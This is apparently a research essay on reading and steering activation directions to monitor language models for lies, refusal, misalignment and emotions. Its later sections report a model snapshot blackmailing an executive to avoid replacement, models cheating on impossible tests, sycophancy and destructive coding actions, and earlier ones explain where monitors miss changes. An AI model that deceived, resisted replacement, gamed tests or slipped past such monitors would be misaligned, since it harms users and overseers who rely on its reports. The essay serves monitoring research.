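Detecting a false statement is easier than detecting a lie, because people and models lie in many ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The researchers collected these lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again with a made-up biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The probes did about as badly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations.

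A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together worked well on each, so one direction can detect every kind in this study, but researchers could not have found it from factual statements alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also found that broad training helps. Its probes for falsehoods, trained on up to 153,000 examples, did well at detecting sabotage by AI agents. In the three largest models, the probes were still improving as the researchers added data. The probes were much weaker in the smallest model of each family.

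Ying and colleagues then tested whether the general direction was the only one. They removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. After they had removed all the directions that several kinds of truth shared, probes trained on a single kind still classified that kind accurately but were close to chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and specialised truth directions, and finding one is no evidence against the other.

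The general direction also worked less well for steering Llama 3.1 8B. It slightly lowered the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, while specialised directions slightly raised it. However, the test used only factual questions, which puts the general direction at a disadvantage because it was built partly from sycophantic lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that what works for detecting deception doesn't always work for controlling it.

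Training a model to be an assistant may encourage sycophancy, and it also seems to make sycophantic lies harder for truth probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Lies about what a model knows pose another problem, because a lie and an honest answer can have the same wording. A model that knows the answer to a hazardous question may reply "I do not know the answer", which is also what an honest model says when it doesn't know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt Mahadik and Skapars's direction for deceptive characters in Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on such cases. At the benchmark's layer, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, meaning that honest answers mostly scored as more deceptive than lies. Adding characters who deny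 what they know improved the ranking, but largely because the new direction responded to the wording of denials. Among identically worded replies at the middle layer, the main persona directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen.

They therefore built a separate knowledge direction. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details of real places that no one had recorded, and wrote the same denial after every question. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, which cannot come from the wording of the reply. It separated lying denials from honest ones with the same wording in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Where it worked, it supplied information that the first direction lacks. This benefit may be limited to false denials, since across the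 whole benchmark, adding the two readings did no better in Llama than the widened persona direction alone.

Whether one direction is enough for detection also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and got an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and each of the six detectors they tested this way caught fewer than half of the lies in every model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes in a deception game and found that they did not consistently rank a model's actual lies correctly.

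### Refusal

The best-known claim for a single direction is about refusal, and its evidence comes from changing models' behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at many layers and token positions, and kept the direction with the best effect on refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga. The result held across five model families, which is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal. It doesn't establish how well activations along the direction detect refusals, or whether other directions would have the same effect.

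Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that other directions also affect refusal. They searched for directions by their effect on refusal, without starting from average activations, and found cones of them with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis directions with no negative weights. For example, if the basis is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then (0.6, 0.8, 0) is in the cone and also affects refusal, while (0.6, −0.8, 0) is outside it because its second weight is negative.

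A monitor that reads only one refusal direction would miss a change in refusal along an orthogonal direction. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The search by Wollschläger and colleagues shows which directions change refusal when an experimenter shifts the model's activations along them, but a model may seldom move along some of these directions by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent, because a change along one can affect the other in later layers. Readings along two orthogonal directions may therefore come from one mechanism.

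In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined what different refusal directions do. They extracted 11 from different kinds of request, including harmful ones, incomplete ones, and ones that treated the model as a human. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Noise probably accounts for some of the difference, because each direction came from only 32 prompts per side.

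Steering along any of the 11 directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but the refusals themselves differed. Steering along the direction derived from requests that treated the model as a human made it stress that it was not one, while the direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal and many features specific to particular styles or topics. One direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, and the extra directions mostly explain how and why it does. However, similar effects under steering don't prove that two vectors represent the same thing.

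Harmfulness is probably the most useful extra direction for monitoring. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it. A model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A simple contrast between harmful and harmless requests tends to mix the two directions, because chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones. Measuring the directions separately distinguishes four cases, since harmfulness can be high or low and so can refusal.

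| Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model is refusing a harmful request |
| High | Low | The model may be about to help with a harmful request |
| Low | High | The model is refusing a harmless request |
| Low | Low | The model is helping with a harmless request |

A monitor that read only refusal could not distinguish the second case from the fourth. A monitor that added the two readings together could not distinguish the second case from the third, though that error would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

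### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from one finetuned model and used it to suppress misaligned behaviour in models finetuned on other datasets. This is evidence that the direction can control misaligned behaviour, and it suggests that different kinds of bad training data change a model in similar ways. It does not show that misalignment has only one representation.

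The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI was one of several that could steer a model towards misalignment. They trained their sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, so the feature existed before the finetuning. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it activated most strongly on those that tried to change which character the model was playing. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret it as a kind of character with many traits rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

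*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after finetuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. More than one feature can therefore control misalignment. The labels also indicate different risks, since a developer would treat a model that has become sarcastic differently from one that has become deceptive. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

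A shared direction can exist alongside several separate features, because a difference of means combines the changes in all of them. For example, three orthogonal features might represent toxicity, sarcasm and deception. If one training run raises them by 3, 1 and 1, and another by 2, 2 and 1, the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.90. A direction taken from the first run would therefore capture most of the change in the second, but it would not show that the second run had raised sarcasm twice as much.

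Neither approach shows which of the model's characters have changed. Finetuning might make every character behave worse, or it might mainly change the assistant, the character the model plays by default. An exploratory analysis from August 2026 tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring how far each character had moved along the original model's assistant axis, then comparing the assistant's movement with that of a typical character. For example, if most characters moved 2 units away from the assistant end and the assistant moved 5, the assistant's excess movement would be 3.

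A single shift common to all the roles accounted for most of the change, but it also appeared in a finetuned model that had stayed aligned. The assistant's movement relative to the other roles was more informative, because within each model family, models with more of it gave misaligned answers more often. This result is tentative because each family had only three to five finetuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful statistical test. If the result holds, a monitor of the default character would also need readings from other roles to distinguish a change in the assistant from the general effect of finetuning.

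## Reading overlapping directions

When a monitor uses several directions for one behaviour, or for related traits such as honesty and candour, the directions overlap, so a single change moves several readings. A fairly simple calculation corrects the readings but makes them noisier. The calculation doesn't explain why the directions overlap. The model may really express the traits together, or the extraction prompts may have mixed them up.

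### Two traits with a cosine similarity of 0.6

Let trait A have the direction (1, 0) and trait B the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their dot product, 0.6, is also their cosine similarity. Suppose finetuning changes only trait A and moves the mean activation by 2 along A's direction, a change of (2, 0). The reading on A rises by 2, and the reading on B rises by 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, although trait B has not changed.

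If the change consists of an amount a of A's direction plus an amount b of B's, the two readings are

reading on A = a + 0.6b

reading on B = 0.6a + b

The coefficients form the Gram matrix, G, which is a table of the dot products between every pair of directions. Here its first row is (1, 0.6) and its second row is (0.6, 1). With any number of traits, the readings equal G times the amounts. Multiplying the readings by the inverse of G therefore recovers the amounts, as long as no direction is a weighted sum of the others:

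amounts = G⁻¹ × readings

For two traits with cosine similarity ρ, this comes to

a = (reading on A − ρ × reading on B) / (1 − ρ²)

and b is the same with A and B swapped. In the example, a = (2 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.64 = 2 and b = (1.2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.64 = 0, which is the right answer. This calculation is called unmixing.

Unmixing can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the raw readings. If A reads 2 and B reads 0, the unmixed amounts are 3.1 and −1.9. Trait B has fallen a long way, but the rise in A has brought B's reading back up to zero.

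Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used the same calculation to steer several traits at once. Their method converts an activation into amounts, sets each amount to a chosen value and converts back, leaving everything outside the span of the directions unchanged. They tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87. When they set the raw projections one after the other, the second adjustment partly undid the first. They measured how much each trait's score varied with the setting of the other trait in its pair. Across five closely related pairs, the standard deviation was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second. With unmixed amounts, it was 0.83 in either order. Unmixing removed the effect of order but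 left a lot of interference, so the traits must also interact in ways that the two directions don't capture.

### The price of unmixing

The unmixed amount of A is itself a projection. In the example, the calculation is the same as taking the dot product of the change with (1, −0.75), a vector at right angles to B with a length of 1.25. If the noise is equally large in every direction of activation space, the noise in a projection grows in proportion to the vector's length. For two traits, unmixing therefore multiplies the noise by

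1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The noise grows by a factor of 1.25 at a cosine similarity of 0.6, about 2.1 at 0.88 and 3.2 at 0.95. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, restoring the original precision takes about 1.6 times as many prompts at 0.6 and about ten times as many at 0.95.

Noise that makes the amount of A look too high also makes the amount of B look too low, so after unmixing, one trait can convincingly appear to have replaced the other when it has not. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the sum of the two amounts is about as precise as one raw reading, while the difference between them is six times as noisy. A monitor can then measure well how far the pair has moved but can hardly tell which trait moved, so using a single axis for both loses little information.

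Leaving a trait off the list causes a different kind of error, which more prompts don't fix. Suppose a third trait, C, has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both A and B, and finetuning moves the model by 2 along C alone. The readings for A and B are both 1.2. A developer who monitors only those two and unmixes them will get 0.75 for each, although neither has changed. If the developer adds C to the list, the unmixed amounts are 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. An unmixed amount of honesty therefore depends on which other traits are on the list, while the raw honesty reading doesn't. Two teams that use the same honesty direction but different lists can disagree about whether honesty changed.

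Adding traits to the list can make each unmixed reading noisier. With more than two traits, the noise in a trait's reading depends on how much of its direction lies in the span of all the others. If every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, unmixing would multiply the noise in each reading by 1.25 for two traits and by 1.47 for seven.

### Whitening and sequential orthogonalisation

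Unmixing keeps the original directions and calculates how much of each one the change contains. Two other methods replace the directions with new ones at right angles to each other, and they give different numbers for the same change.

Symmetric whitening multiplies the readings by G^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is G⁻¹. In effect, it turns A and B away from each other by equal angles, about 18 degrees each in the example, until they are orthogonal, so neither trait gets priority. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) notes that among whitening methods, this one keeps the new variables closest to the old ones, measured by total squared distance.

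Sequential orthogonalisation keeps the first direction unchanged, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, and rescales the remainder to length 1. A third direction would lose whatever lies along the first two, and so on. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) compares five common whitening methods, one of which, Cholesky whitening, does essentially this.

The table shows what each method makes of a change of 2 along A alone.

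| Method | Reading on A | Reading on B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Unmixing | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Symmetric whitening | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Sequential, A first | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, B first | 1.60 | 1.20 |

The last two rows differ because sequential orthogonalisation assigns everything the two directions share to whichever comes first. With A first, the shared part is removed from B, and the reading on B is correctly zero. With B first, the reading on B is as wrong as the raw one, and the reading on A is too low. Putting A first works here only because A is the trait that changed, and it would have failed if B had changed instead. Sequential orthogonalisation makes sense when there is a reason for the order, for example when a developer wants to know whether a new direction adds anything to those already in the monitor.

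Whitening never gives readings of exactly 2 and 0, because the new A direction is no longer quite trait A. It helps when a monitor combines the readings. The squares of the whitened readings add up to 4, the squared length of the change, while the squares of the raw readings add up to 5.44. A sum-of-squares alarm on raw readings therefore counts the shared part twice. Whitening also keeps the noise in each reading at its original level but makes it uncorrelated between readings, which prevents the clusters of false alarms that shared noise causes.

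Whitening usually uses the covariance of the data, which measures how readings vary together, rather than G, which contains only the geometry of the directions. If honesty and harmlessness really fall together across many finetuning runs, the covariance includes that pattern too, and whitening with it removes this real effect of training from the monitor's readings along with the overlap.

### The best vector for reading a trait

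The vector (1, −0.75), which reads the amount of A, is quite different from (1, 0), the direction in which A moves the activations. Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction in recordings of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* against the common habit of treating a classifier's largest weights as showing where a signal is.

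In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it picks up none of the brain signal. They call the vector that extracts a signal a filter, and the vector that shows where the signal appears a pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

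In their second example, two conditions differ by 3 on the first sensor and don't differ on the second, so the pattern is again (1, 0). The noise has a variance of 1.02 on the first sensor and 0.15 on the second, with a covariance of −0.30. Alone, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the second sensor as on the first and raises the correlation to 0.92. When the noise pushes the first sensor up, it tends to push the second down, so adding the second cancels some of the noise.

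Two formulas link the vectors, up to scale:

filter = (noise covariance)⁻¹ × pattern

pattern = (covariance of the data) × filter

The second lets researchers turn a trained classifier into a map of the signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used a version that handles several signals at once to find which brain areas its speech decoder relied on. This version also divides out the covariance of the classifier's outputs.

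In a language model, a difference of means is a pattern, because it records how activations change when the trait is present. A trained probe, such as a logistic regression, is closer to a filter. The pattern (1, 0) and the filter (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, although both belong to the same signal. A low similarity between a persona vector and a probe is therefore weak evidence that they concern different traits. Two probes may also overlap because both subtract the same noise, so their overlap doesn't show that the traits overlap.

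The distinction also explains why a vector can be good for reading and poor for steering. The vector (1, −0.75) equals about 1.56 times A's direction minus 0.94 times B's, so steering along it would add A and subtract B. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that a difference of means steered much better than a logistic regression probe. But using a pattern doesn't guarantee good steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) built vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The vectors helped detect personality, but their steering effects depended strongly on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them.

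### How much trait directions overlap in practice

Chen and colleagues tested whether each persona vector responds specifically to its own trait. They finetuned two open models on datasets that induced evil, sycophancy or made-up facts to different degrees, and compared the shift along each vector with how strongly the model showed each trait. The correlation between the shift along a vector and that vector's own trait was between 0.76 and 0.97. For mismatched pairs, such as the shift along the sycophancy vector and evil behaviour, it was between 0.34 and 0.86.

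The vectors are therefore specific to some degree, but the two ranges overlap, and a mismatched correlation of 0.86 is high. The vectors' geometry could explain the high correlation, as in the two-trait example. The training data could also explain it, since some datasets raised several traits together. For example, a dataset that contained only wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to make things up. A correlation across datasets can't separate the two causes, which would require datasets that change one trait without changing the others.

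Chen and colleagues also read the vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These readings correlated with the trait in the following answer at 0.75 to 0.83, mostly because they distinguished prompts that encouraged a trait from prompts that discouraged it. The correlations were more modest among prompts of one type. The researchers also read the vectors on training data from a large collection of real conversations. Training a model on the samples that scored highest for a trait made the model show more of that trait, even after another language model had filtered out the samples that openly showed it.

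The Big Five are a good test of overlap because psychologists have studied for decades how these traits correlate in people. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, extracted a direction for each trait from text that other researchers had labelled high or low in that trait. The cosine similarities between the directions were as follows.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
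|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

A change of 1 along openness alone would raise the extraversion reading by 0.68, lower the neuroticism reading by 0.48, and raise the agreeableness and conscientiousness readings by about 0.33 each. Unmixing all five traits would correct this but would also multiply the noise in the openness estimate by about 1.5.

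Bhandari and colleagues wanted to steer each trait separately, so they first made all the directions orthogonal. This removed the overlap but made steering substantially weaker, though they give no figures for the drop. They settled on orthogonalising only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They argue that the shared part carries meaning the model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes activations away from their natural range. The arithmetic of filters and patterns gives another reason not to remove all the overlap. Removing extraversion from the openness direction leaves a vector that adds 1.37 of openness and subtracts 0.93 of extraversion for each unit of steering, so it makes the model more introverted as well as more curious.

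The overlap between traits in language models only partly matches the overlap in people. Psychologists often group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism into one broader factor, and extraversion and openness into another. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) steered many models on one Big Five trait at a time and checked whether the other traits moved as this grouping predicts. The other traits moved as predicted in 46% of cases, and no model matched the whole pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as predicted, in only one. A developer therefore has to measure the overlaps in each model instead of assuming they match those found in people.

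Claims of near-orthogonality are also worth checking against the actual cosine similarities. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and described them as approximately orthogonal. But the cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless.

Their steering results show smaller side effects than these cosines suggest. Steering with the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the judge's score for nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, and the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. If the two vectors are about equally long, this steering raised the careless projection by more than steering with the careless vector at a strength of 1, which raised the carelessness score to 83.8. The careless projection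 evidently rose a lot while the model became only a little more careless, so a monitor reading that projection would have overstated the change.

Side effects were also additive. Steering with "inventive" alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, steering with "nervous" alone raised it by 7.7, and steering with both raised it by 8.4. If this held in general, a developer could measure side effects once and correct for them. In another test, changing the strength of "compassionate" moved extraversion by only 1.2 points at most. Feng and colleagues treat this as proof that the vectors are causally independent, but testing one pair can't establish that for all ten, and they needed to test the pairs with the highest cosines.

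Low overlap can also result from the method. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found considerable overlap between personality vectors trained independently, particularly for extraversion and openness, and far less between those trained in sequence. The sequential training was designed to reduce overlap, so the lower cosines are weak evidence that the model treats the traits as separate.

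### Telling artefacts from traits that occur together

Two directions can overlap just because they were computed from shared data. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral average from the average activations for "angry" and for "happy", and neither emotion affects the activations. Both directions are then pure noise, but they share the noise in the neutral average. If the three averages are equally noisy, the expected cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.5.

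In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) measured how much of the overlap between directions in Moshi, an open speech model, came from shared material. Kuli built directions for four emotions from recordings of ten speakers, subtracting the average for neutral speech. Kuli then built each direction twice, from two separate groups of five speakers, and compared directions only across the groups, so that the compared directions shared no speakers. The similarity between different emotions fell by roughly a third.

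The remaining overlap was still large. The angry direction from one group had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other group, and 0.60 with surprise. The happy directions from the two groups had a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happy and surprise. Sad was the exception, with a similarity to itself that was 0.58 higher than to any other emotion. Steering showed the same pattern. The sad direction made Moshi sound sad, but the angry direction made it sound more happy than angry, with average emotion classifier scores of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry.

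Kuli next tried removing the component that the emotions shared. Removing all of it cut the angry score from 0.18 to 0.02, so steering had almost no effect. Removing half raised the angry score to 0.29 but halved the happy one. The surprise score got worse in both cases. A trained probe could classify angry, happy and surprised speech correctly 68% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the activations did contain information that distinguished the three emotions. Training let the probe act as a filter and subtract what the emotions had in common, which a difference of means cannot do.

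The same split works for text. A developer divides the extraction prompts and questions into two halves with nothing in common, builds each trait direction from each half, and compares across the halves. Because each half is noisier than the full set, the comparison needs a correction:

corrected similarity = (A from one half · B from the other) / √(A's agreement with itself × B's agreement with itself)

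If separate estimates of A have a similarity of 0.8, as do separate estimates of B, and the similarity between A and B is 0.48, the corrected similarity is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. A corrected value near zero would mean that the overlap in the full data came from shared material. In Moshi, the corrected similarity between happy and surprise is above 0.9, so they are nearly the same direction for these recordings.

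The split removes only what differs between the halves. If one helper model wrote all the prompts and always mixed some flattery into warmth, both halves will contain the flattery and the overlap will remain. Splitting along the suspected cause is better, for example by using different helper models or different topics for the two halves.

Ogasawara and colleagues wanted to separate warmth from sycophancy for uses such as therapy. Steering Llama 2 against sycophancy cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5, while steering towards warmth barely changed its sycophancy score, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why the side effect was mostly one-way, though sycophancy may have been too high to rise much further. When they steered against sycophancy and towards warmth together, simple addition gave a warmth score of 30.0 and their unmixed method gave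 43.0, still well below the original 61.5.

The overlap between the warmth and sycophancy directions may come from the data. Some examples seem to show both traits, although each was meant to show only one, and hardly any are warm without being sycophantic. The remedy is to collect examples of all four combinations and compute the warmth direction separately among sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. If the two results agree and no longer overlap with sycophancy, the old overlap came from the examples. If the model does not produce warm responses without flattery even when prompted to, the traits probably do occur together in that model, and no calculation on the existing directions will show what one looks like without the other.

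## Whether a direction measures what its label says

Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate because most examples of one trait also contained the other. A direction can mix a trait with something else in the same way even if it overlaps with no other direction on the monitor's list. Researchers name a direction after the trait in their prompts, but the calculation returns whatever differed between the two sets of text. If every desperate character in the examples is also short of money, the "desperate" direction may partly measure money trouble.

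The 171 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a good case for studying this problem, because the researchers tested them in many ways and Anthropic has since used such vectors to study misbehaviour in a later model.

### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vindictive", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for every combination of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue, bodily sensations and circumstances. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion vector is the average for that emotion's stories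 minus the average across all the emotions. The persona vectors described earlier are also differences of means, but the average subtracted is that of an opposite trait.

The subtraction should largely cancel the topics, which are the same for every emotion, but not the circumstances the writer invented to suit each emotion. For example, one topic was finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a desperate version, the character is there to sell his belongings because his rent cheque has bounced.

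The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components that explained half the variance in its activations. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those components. For example, if activations on neutral text varied only in the third coordinate, an emotion vector of (3, 4, 1) would become (3, 4, 0). This removes patterns that are common in neutral text, but not a confound that appears only alongside the emotion, like the bounced cheque.

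### Tests of the labels

The vectors gave high readings on documents that illustrated the matching emotion, and on users' messages that implied an emotion without naming it. A more demanding test changed little except the dose in a message where a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000 mg. The messages contained no frightened language, so the vector can't have been responding to that. But the user isn't frightened either, so the reading may reflect danger as much as terror.

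Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the vectors with human ratings of 45 of the emotions. The first principal component of the vectors, which explained 26% of the variance, correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant people rate an emotion). The second, which explained 15%, correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how intense they rate it). This matches a standard picture in psychology, but it is weak evidence for the individual labels because, as the researchers point out, a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure.

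*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested that suspicion. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and extracted the 171 vectors from the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The valence correlation was 0.72. The arousal correlation was 0.67, but it depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell then repeated the analysis on the token embeddings, the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each token before processing any context. The valence correlation was already 0.48 there, while the arousal correlation was only 0.18. A good part of the valence axis therefore comes from which words tend to appear in pleasant and unpleasant stories.

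Hollowell also searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token on which each vector's reading was highest. About 52% of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions did so 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors were only somewhat better than chance. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

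Closely related labels often picked out the same text. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors had only 72 distinct peaks out of a possible 320, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell compares the fear vectors at these extremes to a single detector of racing hearts. This may be because the story instructions told the writer to use bodily sensations.

However, the passages around the peaks mostly fit the vectors' labels, and every vector's score was at least one standard deviation higher on its own stories than on ordinary text. The vectors seem reliable enough to find an emotional passage, but a monitor shouldn't treat the single highest-scoring token as the location of the emotion, or count "frightened" and "scared" as separate findings.

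### Steering and misbehaviour

Steering gave stronger evidence that the vectors affect the model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues first asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. It tended to prefer activities with a high "blissful" reading (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those with a high "hostile" one (−0.74). Steering with 35 of the vectors while the model read about an activity shifted its preferences roughly in line with these correlations. A valence axis would describe this pattern well, because pleasant emotions raised preference and unpleasant ones lowered it.

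The results for blackmail were different. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised such tests too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" with a vector 5% as long as a typical activation raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" with a vector of the same length raised it to 66%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero in both cases.

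Valence cannot explain these results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering slightly towards "angry" increased blackmail, but steering strongly towards it made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts about it.

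The researchers next gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Over the range of steering strengths they tried, increasing "desperate" raised the cheating rate from about 5% to 70%, and increasing "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%. But steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. The unsteered model politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, but when steered towards "loving" it called the paintings a profound gift.

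### The valence reversal

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety that includes readings from emotion vectors. Part of it covers destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue each one many times.

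Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration and paranoia made them less common. Without steering, readings on positive emotions were also higher just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, and readings on negative emotions were lower. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

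Elsewhere in the same document, negative emotions are the warning sign. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, its "desperate" and "frustrated" readings rose, sometimes before it cheated. In one session, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. The link with cheating in Mythos Preview is only a correlation, but the steering results from Sonnet 4.5 make a causal link more plausible.

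| Behaviour | Model | Steering that made it more common | Steering that made it less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Sonnet 4.5, early snapshot | Towards desperate, away from calm | Towards calm, happy or sad |
| Cheating on impossible tests | Sonnet 4.5 | Towards desperate, away from calm | Towards calm, away from desperate |
| Sycophancy | Sonnet 4.5 | Towards happy, loving or calm | Away from happy, loving or calm |
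| Destructive actions | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Towards peaceful or relaxed | Towards frustration or paranoia |

A developer who reduced the emotion vectors to valence would have to decide which end of the axis was dangerous. An alarm for low valence could catch desperation before cheating, but it would miss the relaxed state that comes before a destructive action. An alarm for high valence would miss the desperation. Alarms at both ends would flag a large share of ordinary happy and sad conversations.

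Separate readings solve only part of this problem. They distinguish "desperate" from "sad", which valence cannot do. But "peaceful" and "relaxed", which are similar to "calm", had the opposite effect on destructive actions to the effect "calm" had on cheating. The two results come from different models and different tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Either way, a developer can't tell whether a high calm reading is good or bad without knowing what the model is doing.

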